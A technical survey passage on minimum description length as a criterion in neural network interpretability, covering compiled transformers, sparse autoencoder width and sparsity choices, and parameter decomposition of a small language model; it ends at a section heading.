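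The trainable version again uses noisy weights and the bits-back description length. Both the prior and the noise are mixtures of Gaussians, and groups of weights share one learned prior. All layers share the same weights, so extra depth adds nothing to the description length. Suppose the prior for the program tokens puts half its probability in a narrow peak at −1 and half in one at +1. Fixing a token at either value then takes exactly one bit, while an unused token can keep the prior's distribution and take no bits. Shaw and colleagues proved that this objective is also asymptotically optimal, and gradient descent can minimize it, at least in principle.

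### Parity and the failure to find short solutions

To test the objective, Shaw and colleagues trained 42-layer transformers to decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. They trained on 100,000 sequences of up to 20 symbols and tested on sequences of 21 to 40. They compared random starting weights with weights that ALTA had compiled from a short program.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Model term, bits | Data term, bits | Accuracy on longer sequences, per cent |
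|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Data term only | – | 25 | 56.4 |
| Random | Both terms | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4 |
| Compiled | Both terms | 870 | 0 | 100 |

All three networks classified the training sequences perfectly. The compiled network scores far better on the objective, with a total about 3,000 times shorter, and is the only one that handles longer sequences. But training from random weights did not produce a network close to it. Replacing the optimizer, Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent lengthened the data term to 158,000 bits and lowered the accuracy on longer sequences to 49.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

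The same problem occurred in a much smaller network with 16 hidden units, which only had to copy four binary digits. Weights set by hand had a total of 99 bits. When training started from random weights, the result depended on beta, the multiplier on the model term.

| Beta | Model term, bits | Data term, bits | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2,640 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1,900 | 63 |
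| 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 288 | 54 | 100 |

With beta at 1 the network learned almost nothing, much like the useless solution of 1993. This time the criterion did not cause the failure, because the useless network has by far the longest total in the table. The best trained network, with beta at 0.01, needed more than three times as many bits as the one set by hand. Shaw and colleagues suspect that the learned prior was part of the problem, because it had merged into a single broad peak and the short solution needs several narrow ones.

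### What an additive constant leaves open

As with Kolmogorov complexity, a guarantee "up to an additive constant" may not determine which model has the shorter description in a small case. Suppose two universal codes never differ by more than c bits on any model. If the first code makes network A 100 bits shorter than network B, the second may still make B shorter whenever c exceeds 50. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either code, since both satisfy it.

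In the proof for transformers, the constant includes the weights that simulate the computer. These must be described before any program, and for a small task they may take far more bits than the solution. The recurrent network that counts a's and b's takes only 139 bits to describe in the fraction code, so even a constant of a few hundred bits could reverse its ranking against any other network of similar size. The parity network holds its algorithm in its ordinary weights instead of simulating a computer, and it leaves the program tokens unused. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees probably do not apply to so small a task.

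Even with larger samples, the result still depends partly on the code. Yang and colleagues prove that if a more general description language makes no rule more than a constant factor longer, switching to it weakens the guarantee for new data from the same source by at most about that factor. But the two languages may lead to different rules that agree on data from this source and disagree on other data. In their example, a language model that sees all the steps of a nested calculation can learn to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training.

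### Small weights at a fixed precision

A universal code is hard to minimize, so it would be convenient if an ordinary penalty on the size of weights could replace it. Abudy and colleagues object that one small weight can encode a whole book in its digits. Musat's 2026 theorem avoids this objection by fixing the precision of the weights, so the positions of the non-zero weights encode the information.

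A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million positions, and there are about 2^11,400 ways to choose 1,000 of them for the non-zero weights. If those weights all equal one step, their values carry no information, but their positions encode about 11,400 bits, or about 11 per non-zero weight. The proof uses this in both directions. Listing the positions of the non-zero weights turns any network into a program, and a small circuit in a network that repeats its layer can read a program from such a matrix and run it. The theorem's formula, K / log₂ K, divides the length K of the shortest program by log₂ K because the number of bits per non-zero weight grows as log₂ K.

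Weight size can therefore measure information when the precision is fixed, but the theorem is asymptotic, and even a program of ten million bits is far from the limit. For a program of that length, the formula gives about 430,000 non-zero weights, whereas the matrix in Musat's construction would use about two million. The best penalty strength also depends on the logarithm of the shortest total description length, which nobody knows before training.

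### Short codes and visible parts

Pruning removes weights or units, so it shortens a description only when the redundant parts can be removed without changing the function. In y = abx, only the product of the weights a and b matters, but setting either to zero makes the output zero. Making this network smaller requires merging the two weights into one. The language models in the Pythia experiment may contain much redundancy of this kind, and removing attention heads was the only method whose results were too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

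The coefficient does not distinguish a sparse network from a dense one that computes the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. For example, a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs can copy its input through four weights of 1, with the other four weights at zero. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the next layer makes all eight weights about 0.71 in absolute value. The function and the coefficient are unchanged, but a reader now has to trace eight connections instead of two separate paths.

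A program's apparent size can also depend on where the network stores it. Shaw and colleagues describe an alternative that stores a program of z bits in the network's ordinary layers instead of in the program tokens. The number of weights it occupies then grows as z², and replacing the matrices with products of smaller ones would not compress them effectively. Conversely, a matrix with few non-zero weights can encode a long, patternless program in the positions of those weights. Pruning by description length therefore needs a code that uses few bits for absent connections and counts the bits needed to specify which connections remain.

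## Choosing the width and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

Pruning makes a network smaller. Researchers can also leave the network as it is and look for a sparse description of its activations. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_D v_D

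An encoder computes the feature values z from the activations x, and nearly all of them are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by its own fixed direction v and adds the results to a constant vector b. The D directions form a dictionary of width D. L0 is the average number of active (non-zero) features per input.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an SAE describes the activations at one token at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.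 Researchers hope that each SAE feature corresponds to only one concept.

The usual training loss, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), combines the reconstruction error with a term that encourages sparsity. Researchers must choose the width and the strength of that term themselves. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares widths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the model's 4,096 activations. The widest autoencoder had the lowest error, but the researchers chose the factor of 4 as a compromise between error, sparsity and the resources needed to have another language model label every feature.

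Minimizing the number of active features (L0) does not determine the width either, because it favours ever wider dictionaries. If two features often occur together, adding a feature for the combination replaces two active features with one. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate direction for every activation vector in the data. L0 is then 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary is only a lookup table and captures nothing that different inputs have in common.

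### The activations as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest message, and call the result an MDL-SAE. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active features and their values. The receiver runs the decoder and obtains the activations to within an agreed tolerance. Per token, the length is at most about

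L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here B is the number of bits for each value, and log₂ D bits identify which feature it belongs to. Doubling the width adds one bit per active feature, so a wider dictionary has to reduce L0 enough to compensate.

Unlike an ordinary two-part code, this message leaves out the residual error, so Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only SAEs that meet the same error tolerance. They train SAEs with various widths and sparsities, round the feature values as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and select the SAE with the shortest code. For the final comparison, they replace the bound with the entropy of each feature's rounded values, which gives a shorter code length because common values get short codewords.

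They illustrate the bound with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 768 activations per token at each layer. They compare a publicly available SAE with two extremes, sending the raw activations and using a "one-hot" dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. With 7 bits per value, the formula gives:

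| Code | L0 | Width | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One-hot dictionary | 1 | 50,257^128 | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |
| Raw activations | – | – | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the one-hot dictionary because they multiplied 1,999 by 7. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. This correction moves the one-hot dictionary from last place to second, behind the SAE. Its code is less than half as long as that of the raw activations and 1.4 times as long as the SAE's.

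The comparison with raw activations also favours the SAE, because the SAE reproduces only 93 per cent of their variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair for this reason, but the effect is large. By a standard result of information theory, a code that is allowed to lose 7 per cent of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per activation, or 1,473 bits per token, if it encodes many tokens together. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the formula includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 active features. The receiver does not need this order, and omitting it saves log₂(65!), or 302 bits, which reduces the total to about 1,100 bits per token. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not show which code is shorter, but they suggest that the SAE's advantage is much smaller than the nearly fourfold one in the table.

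### When the dictionary's own length matters

The table leaves out the dictionary. The sender transmits it only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the number of tokens grows. The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million values. At 7 bits each, they take 134 million bits, as much as the codes for about 96,000 tokens. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations at 7 bits per value, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 500 million tokens. Spread over that many tokens, the dictionary would add only 0.27 bits per token.

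The description length of the one-hot dictionary never becomes negligible, because the dictionary has about 10^602 entries, far more than any data set has tokens. Keeping only the entries that occur in the data does not help, because most of them are then used for only one token. Each such token requires sending a complete entry of 5,376 bits as well as the entry's number, which takes more bits than sending the raw activations.

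If we didn't count the bits needed to send the dictionary, the one-hot code could be far shorter than in the table. GPT-2's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a receiver who has decoded the earlier tokens needs only the next one to find the right entry. Sending that token takes 15.6 bits, which is 90 times shorter than the SAE's code, although the message is just the text. The case for the SAE over a lookup table therefore depends on counting the dictionary's bits.

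### A trial on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the whole procedure on MNIST, training SAEs directly on the images instead of on a network's activations. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each non-zero value to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001. Among SAEs with the same error, they found three regimes:

| Dictionary | What dominates the code length | What the features look like |
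|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many active features | The values of the active features | Points and small fragments of digits |
| Intermediate, shortest code | Values and feature numbers in balance | Longer strokes that several digits share |
| Wide, few active features | Identifying which features are active | Nearly complete digits, similar to training images |

The strokes are arguably the most useful parts, because a person could describe many digits with them. But this judgement comes from looking at a sample of features, and the experiment did not test whether people understood the strokes better.

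The code lengths in this trial cover only the feature values, not the dictionary itself. Each feature in the dictionary has 784 pixels at 5 bits each, which would add 0.065 bits per image when spread over the 60,000 training images, so a thousand features would add 65 bits per image. Including the dictionary would lengthen the code most for wide dictionaries, so it could only move the minimum towards a narrower one.

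### Feature splitting

Widening an SAE's dictionary often splits a general feature into several specific ones. Some of these splits reveal a real distinction, but others seem wasteful, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to show when description length favours a split.

Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of tokens. A dictionary with one feature for each concept can represent both together by adding the two features. A split dictionary has three features that are never active at the same time: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If every feature is either on or off, each feature's description length is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice, which is 0.469 bits for a probability of 0.1.

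| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8 per cent | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The split always lowers L0, but it shortens the code only if A and B occur together on more than about 2.5 per cent of tokens, which is a quarter of the tokens with A. The third feature also needs its own dictionary entry, which takes 5,376 bits for GPT-2. Even with the saving of 0.253 bits per token in the second row, the split shortens the total description only after about 21,000 tokens.

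Whether to split also depends on the code. The calculation above encodes the features as if they were independent. If the sender instead transmits A first and then encodes B based on whether A is present, two features take only 0.680 bits in the second row, and the third feature is no longer worth adding.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code of this kind for concepts in a hierarchy, such as animals and birds. Suppose 20 per cent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" have an L0 of 0.2 and take 0.938 bits. A code that sends "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 0.922 bits, but minimizing L0 would never select it because its L0 is higher, at 0.3.

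### Features that can be understood one at a time

A short code can still be impossible to interpret. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of one feature could then depend on the values of all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs to check for such interactions, far too many for anyone to study. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations. This requirement restricts the choice of decoder before the search for the shortest code begins. An ordinary SAE satisfies it because its decoder only adds directions, and they argue that a hierarchy of features also does if people read each tree as a unit.

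A linear decoder guarantees that the features add up to the activations, but the later layers of the network may still respond to combinations of features in unexpected ways. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets and recorded how the model's behaviour changed, for example its preference for the correct verb form. They then predicted the effect of removing new subsets by adding up the effects of single features.

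These sums ranked the new subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 over 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. The result depended on the SAE's particular directions. For verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, single effects left 2.2 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 12.0 per cent when Ma and colleagues rotated the directions within the same space. Additivity was much weaker when they steered the model's answers to exam questions by combining feature directions, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for single effects and 0.78 with pair terms added. Someone who knows what each feature does can therefore predict the effect of removing several features fairly well, but the effect of steering with them less reliably.

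### A larger test on a vision model

No published study seems to have chosen SAEs for a language model both by description length and by the usual plots of sparsity against error, then compared them on an independent test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an explanation is by the number of bits needed for the feature values, but does not test the choice of dictionary. The closest large test is *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which applies the description-length criterion to DINOv3, a network for analysing images.

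Fel and colleagues asked whether a feature should be a single direction or a block of several directions that are active together. A block can represent a concept that varies, such as a curve at any angle, whereas an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each range of angles. They trained 288 dictionaries with different widths, numbers of active blocks and block sizes. The error fell whenever any of the three increased, so they could not use it to choose between the dictionaries.

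Fel and colleagues calculate the description length per activation vector by adding four parts: the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the bits for the values inside those blocks, the bits for the residual error down to a chosen level of detail, and the dictionary's code length divided by the number of vectors it serves. The dictionary's code length is a BIC penalty on its free parameters. To choose the level of detail, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely until its performance suffered. The model could still recognize and outline objects when only 80 per cent of the variance remained, but it needed about 90 per cent to estimate depth.

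Blocks save bits mainly because one number identifies several directions. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block contains three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 would take 497 bits. Larger blocks also need more values, and for one of the three designs the total description length was shortest with two to four directions per block. For another, the best size was between one and three (a block of one is an ordinary SAE feature). Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust the general preference for small blocks more than any exact size.

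They also checked how well a single feature could detect each of 1,000 kinds of object, and blocks did better than ordinary SAE features at every sparsity they tried. This supports the choice based on description length, but the comparison gives blocks an advantage. For each kind of object, the researchers fitted the most useful direction within a block, but they couldn't do this for an ordinary feature because it has only one direction.

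All these methods require training many dictionaries and then comparing them, which Ayonrinde and colleagues list as a limitation. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead uses a training objective with three terms, for the residual, the feature values and each dictionary entry in use. The paper interprets these terms as code lengths, but the user sets the weight of the feature-value term, so the sum is a number of bits only if that weight happens to match a real code.

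### Short codes with the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot select L0 for a given width, because the comparison requires SAEs with nearly equal errors. At a fixed width, allowing more active features normally reduces the error, so SAEs with different L0 rarely have errors close enough to compare. If the comparison instead includes every SAE below a maximum error, the one with the lowest L0 usually has the shortest code, so the choice of maximum determines which L0 is selected.

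In one experiment, artificial activations were generated from 50 known directions, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the directions. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed directions that tended to occur together, and its mean squared error was 2.73. The true directions, also limited to 5 at a time, had a higher error of 4.88. Someone choosing a dictionary from a plot of sparsity against error would therefore pick the wrong one.

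Minimizing description length would lead to the same mistake if the tolerance were loose. At 7 bits per value, the formula gives 63 bits for 5 active features and 139 for 11, so any tolerance above 2.73 would favor the mixed dictionary over the correct one. A much tighter tolerance would rule out the mixed dictionary and could favor the correct one. Fel and colleagues count the residual in bits, which lets them compare SAEs with different errors, but someone still has to choose the level of detail.

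Nobody knows the true L0 for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of width 32,768 on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and tested how well a few features could predict known properties of the text. Predictions were best at an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. By the formula, the code takes 4,400 bits with 200 active features and 2,200 with 100. Minimizing description length would therefore select the better SAE only if the tolerance excluded the sparser one.

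Even perfect training can favour mixed features. In the example of A and B, suppose that the two concepts occur together in 8 per cent of tokens, their directions are perpendicular with length 1, and the dictionary has room for one feature. A feature for A takes 0.469 bits and has an average squared error of 0.10, because it always misses B. A feature for the combination takes 0.402 bits and has an error of 0.04. The mixed feature therefore gives a shorter code and a smaller error, although it represents neither concept on its own.

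Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this effect in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They measure code length by L0 and leave out the dictionary. For perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent, they prove that if the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an unmixed SAE can match its error only with a higher L0. The increase depends on how often the concepts occur together in the data. Real activations are less orderly, but the example shows that the problem can also arise when the code is measured in bits.

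*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares several kinds of SAE on a larger set of artificial data with known features. Matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the activations from smaller parts of their dictionary, recovered the features best despite a high error. All the SAEs had the same width, so the formula gives them the same code length at equal L0. If the error tolerance is strict, matching pursuit SAEs can meet it with fewer active features, and description length then favours them despite their poor feature recovery.

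It is hard to check whether the same happens in language models, because researchers must rely on indirect measures of feature quality. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine of them and found that none clearly followed the trade-off their theory predicts. A score from a language model that judges explanations of features moved in the opposite direction to the prediction in 89 per cent of the relevant comparisons, though this could also mean that the theory does not fit real SAEs. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

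Even a correct width and L0 would not determine which features an SAE learns. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite work in which standard SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared as few as 30 per cent of their features. In their own experiments, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, were more consistent. When they paired the features from two runs, the average similarity between directions was about 0.80, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Two such dictionaries have the same width and L0, so the formula assigns them the same length and cannot be used to choose between them.

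## Describing the parameters of a trained language model

An SAE describes a network's activations, while parameter decomposition describes its weights by splitting them into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derived three requirements from the MDL principle. The parts should sum to the network's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. The paper measures simplicity by matrix rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix reads or writes. Its method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

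### A language model in rank-one pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, and split the other 24 weight matrices, which contain 28 million weights in total, into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece takes the component of its input along one direction and outputs a proportional amount of a second direction. For example, one piece responds to the word "it".

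The decomposition replaced 28 million weights with up to 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. Processing a token required an average of 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 pieces contain between 1 and 3 per cent as many numbers as the original weights. All 9,972 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the decomposition may shorten the description only when counting just the pieces needed for each token.

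To find the pieces, a second network estimates the importance of every piece for every token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 stays in full, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any factor, down to nothing, without changing the output much. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Change in the output when unneeded pieces shrink at random | 0.5 |
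| Adversarial removal | Change in the output when an optimizer shrinks them in the most damaging way it can find | 0.5 |
| Importance | Number of pieces that each token needs | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that many tokens need | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces | 10,000,000 |

The first two terms measure the change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the reduced model's. They correspond to the data term, while the importance and frequency terms correspond to the model term.

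Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be too weak a test, because a lookup table with a separate piece for every input would pass it. The removal terms also cover cases where any combination of the unneeded pieces stays in place. The lookup table would fail in these cases, because pieces made for other inputs would distort its output.

The multipliers are far smaller than real code lengths. For a piece needed on 2 per cent of tokens, the importance and frequency terms together add about 0.001 nats per use. Naming one of 9,972 pieces with codewords of equal length takes 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats, which is more than the 8.1 nats per token that the whole model saves over guessing uniformly among its 50,277 tokens. A literal code for the text would therefore use hardly any pieces, so the researchers have to decide how much accuracy justifies using a piece.

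### Why frequent use takes more bits

Counting the pieces needed per token does not penalize a piece that serves two unrelated purposes on different tokens. Splitting it in two would not change the number of pieces per token, so the importance term does not favor the split. Rank does not rule out such a piece either, because rank-one pieces that share an input or output direction add up to another rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece had one role for positive inputs and another for negative ones.

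The frequency penalty closes the loophole by charging a piece roughly N log₂ N, where N is the number of tokens that need it. The argument for the logarithm starts from precision. If each number in a piece has b bits, its rounding error is proportional to 2^−b. Suppose that this error has no effect on tokens that don't need the piece, and that it raises the divergence on each of the others by an amount proportional to the error to the power m. Keeping the total increase below a fixed tolerance then requires

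b > (1/m) log₂ N + constant

Bushnaq and colleagues do not specify a value for m. But if the pieces reproduce the original output exactly, an error in either direction can only increase the divergence, so m should normally be 2. The precision then grows as ½ log₂ N. This is again the BIC penalty, where the sample consists of the tokens that need the piece.

The extra factor of N arises because the penalty counts a piece again for every token that needs it, as if each token's description went to a different receiver. For a piece needed by 1,000 tokens, the penalty is proportional to 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or 9,967. Two pieces needed by 500 tokens each come to 8,969, so splitting lowers the penalty. If a single receiver got the whole list once, splitting would lengthen the description, because each number in the original piece would take about ½ log₂ 1,000 = 5.0 bits and the two numbers replacing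 it would take 9.0 in total. The penalty therefore suits a description of one token at a time rather than of the whole network.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at this form largely by trial and error. The derivation also assumes that all pieces and tokens are equally sensitive to rounding, which is probably not exactly true.

### Accuracy compared with transcoders

The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats per token. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces included and 2.94 with only those of non-zero importance. The second figure is noticeably worse, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8 per cent of its training.

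For comparison, the researchers trained transcoders, which replace a model's feed-forward layers with wider layers that have only a few active features. The rank-one pieces had a lower loss than the transcoders at the same sparsity, whether sparsity meant active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters. But the pieces had an advantage because their training used the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate the output of each layer.

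This lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats per token, for transcoders that each replace one layer.

| Method | Condition used in training | Another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders that receive the original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders that receive activations with errors from earlier layers | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
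| Transcoders trained with one layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Rank-one pieces | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders in the second row had learned to compensate for each other's errors, which helps only when those errors are present. The pieces are less accurate than the best transcoders under matched conditions, but their accuracy hardly changes between conditions. They also showed little sign of feature splitting. With eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

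The pieces themselves can vary between runs even when their number is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from other random starting points, the directions that the pieces write had an average best-match similarity of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical directions. The average was 0.44 for single-layer transcoders trained on the final output and 0.81 for those trained in the usual way. The researchers doubt that there is a single correct decomposition.

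### Failure under longer attacks

The stricter test is whether unneeded pieces can really shrink in any combination. An optimizer searched for the most damaging combination, with the same settings for all 128 sequences in a batch. The damage depended on how many steps it took:

| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
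| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the reduced model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, although the optimizer changed only parts that were supposedly unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete resistance. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each shift the same value by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random subsets typically shift it by a few tenths at most, but keeping only the upward ones shifts it by 5. A good decomposition could therefore fail on a subset that nobody would choose in practice. But the researchers can't say how much resistance is enough, and they think much more is achievable. Until that is achieved, it remains unclear whether the adversarial term serves its purpose, which is to let explanations of single inputs be combined into an explanation of the whole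 model.

### Grouping pieces by description length

A mechanism may involve several matrices, while a rank-one piece belongs to only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also group pieces by minimizing

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens that need at least one piece from group i, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in that group. The first part is the length of the group's index, for a receiver who already has the whole list. The second part is the length of the pieces themselves, for a receiver who sees only one token's description. The hyperparameter α sets the balance between them.

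The search starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually a pair whose merger lowers the total most. For two pieces that equally many tokens need, let c be the share of one piece's tokens that also need the other. Merging saves an index whenever both are needed, but it adds an unnecessary piece whenever only one is. With many groups, merging shortens the total if

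α < ½ log₂ k × c / (1 − c)

The grouping depends heavily on alpha. With about 10,000 groups, two pieces merge when their overlap c exceeds 13 per cent if alpha is 1, 60 per cent if alpha is 10, and 94 per cent if alpha is 100. If alpha is zero, the best solution is a single group containing the whole network, because its index takes no bits. If alpha were the actual length of a small piece, which is 12,288 bits at 8 bits per number, only pieces with an overlap above 99.9 per cent would merge. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune alpha carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most single pieces already seemed interpretable. The method also misses mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, because it counts only pieces needed at the same position.

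### What is being described

Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short account of the computation, including what the nonlinear functions do. They call the length of the parameter list "merely a proxy measure".

A description length based on rank and frequency does not capture how pieces interact. Suppose two pieces each add 0.8 to the input of a ReLU unit with a bias of −1. Either piece alone leaves the unit's output at 0, but together they raise it to 0.6. Two pieces that feed separate units and never interact could have the same rank and frequency, and so the same description length. Rank and frequency may fail in other ways too, and Bushnaq and colleagues know of no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

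The description also depends on whether the target is a network's behaviour or the reason for it. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT operations. The circuit takes eight yes-or-no inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. If the outputs are the data, the shortest model is "always TRUE", which leaves out how the circuit produces that result.

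ARC instead counts the bits needed to state facts about this circuit, plus the bits of surprise that remain in its outputs given those facts. Without any facts, the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last operation is OR takes 1 bit and makes TRUE the more likely output, which lowers the total to about 107 bits. Stating that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the outputs.

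A description can also cover only some of the inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed only the parts of the same language model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took 1,638 pieces instead of 9,972 and about 7 per cent of the computation, and the adversarial divergence was 0.45. A model made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. The paper warns that if several mechanisms do the same job, the decomposition may find only some of them.

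### Bounding the error instead of adding it

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) question whether the two parts of a description length should be added when describing a trained network. With noisy measurements, the sum determines how much of the variation a model should explain and how much it should treat as noise. A known network has no noise, so every deviation from it is an error in the explanation. They therefore minimize the explanation's complexity subject to a limit on its error, much as Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs only at the same tolerance.

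An invented example shows the difference. Suppose five explanations of a language model each predict the next token, as the model does. The divergence is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode text generated by the model when using an explanation's predictions instead of the model's own. The last three columns add these extra bits to the length of the explanation.

| Explanation | Length, bits | Divergence, bits per token | Total, 1,000 tokens | Total, 10,000 tokens | Total, 1,000,000 tokens |
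|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| B | 300 | 0.10 | 400 | 1,300 | 100,300 |
| C | 800 | 0.06 | 860 | 1,400 | 60,800 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Exact copy | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The sum selects B for 1,000 tokens, D for 10,000 and the exact copy for a million. But the number of tokens is arbitrary, because a known network can generate unlimited text. A large enough number always leads to the exact copy. With a limit on the divergence, the choice doesn't depend on the number of tokens. A limit of 0.2 selects B, and 0.02 selects D.

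The two forms can also disagree for every number of tokens. A limit of 0.07 on the error selects C, but the sum never does, because B has a shorter total than C below 12,500 tokens and D has a shorter total than C above 4,000. The multipliers of Bushnaq and colleagues play the same role as the number of tokens here. Both forms require choosing a number, but a limit on the error is easier to relate to the explanation's purpose.

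Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to every component as well as to the final output. They treat a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box computes a function. Someone given the explanation of a box should be able to reconstruct its function to within the tolerance, and the explanations should combine along the wires into an explanation of the whole network. If every box can be reconstructed exactly, the whole network can be too. With a tolerance above zero, errors can grow as they pass through later boxes, for example if one of them multiplies its input by ten.

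### The parsimony criterion

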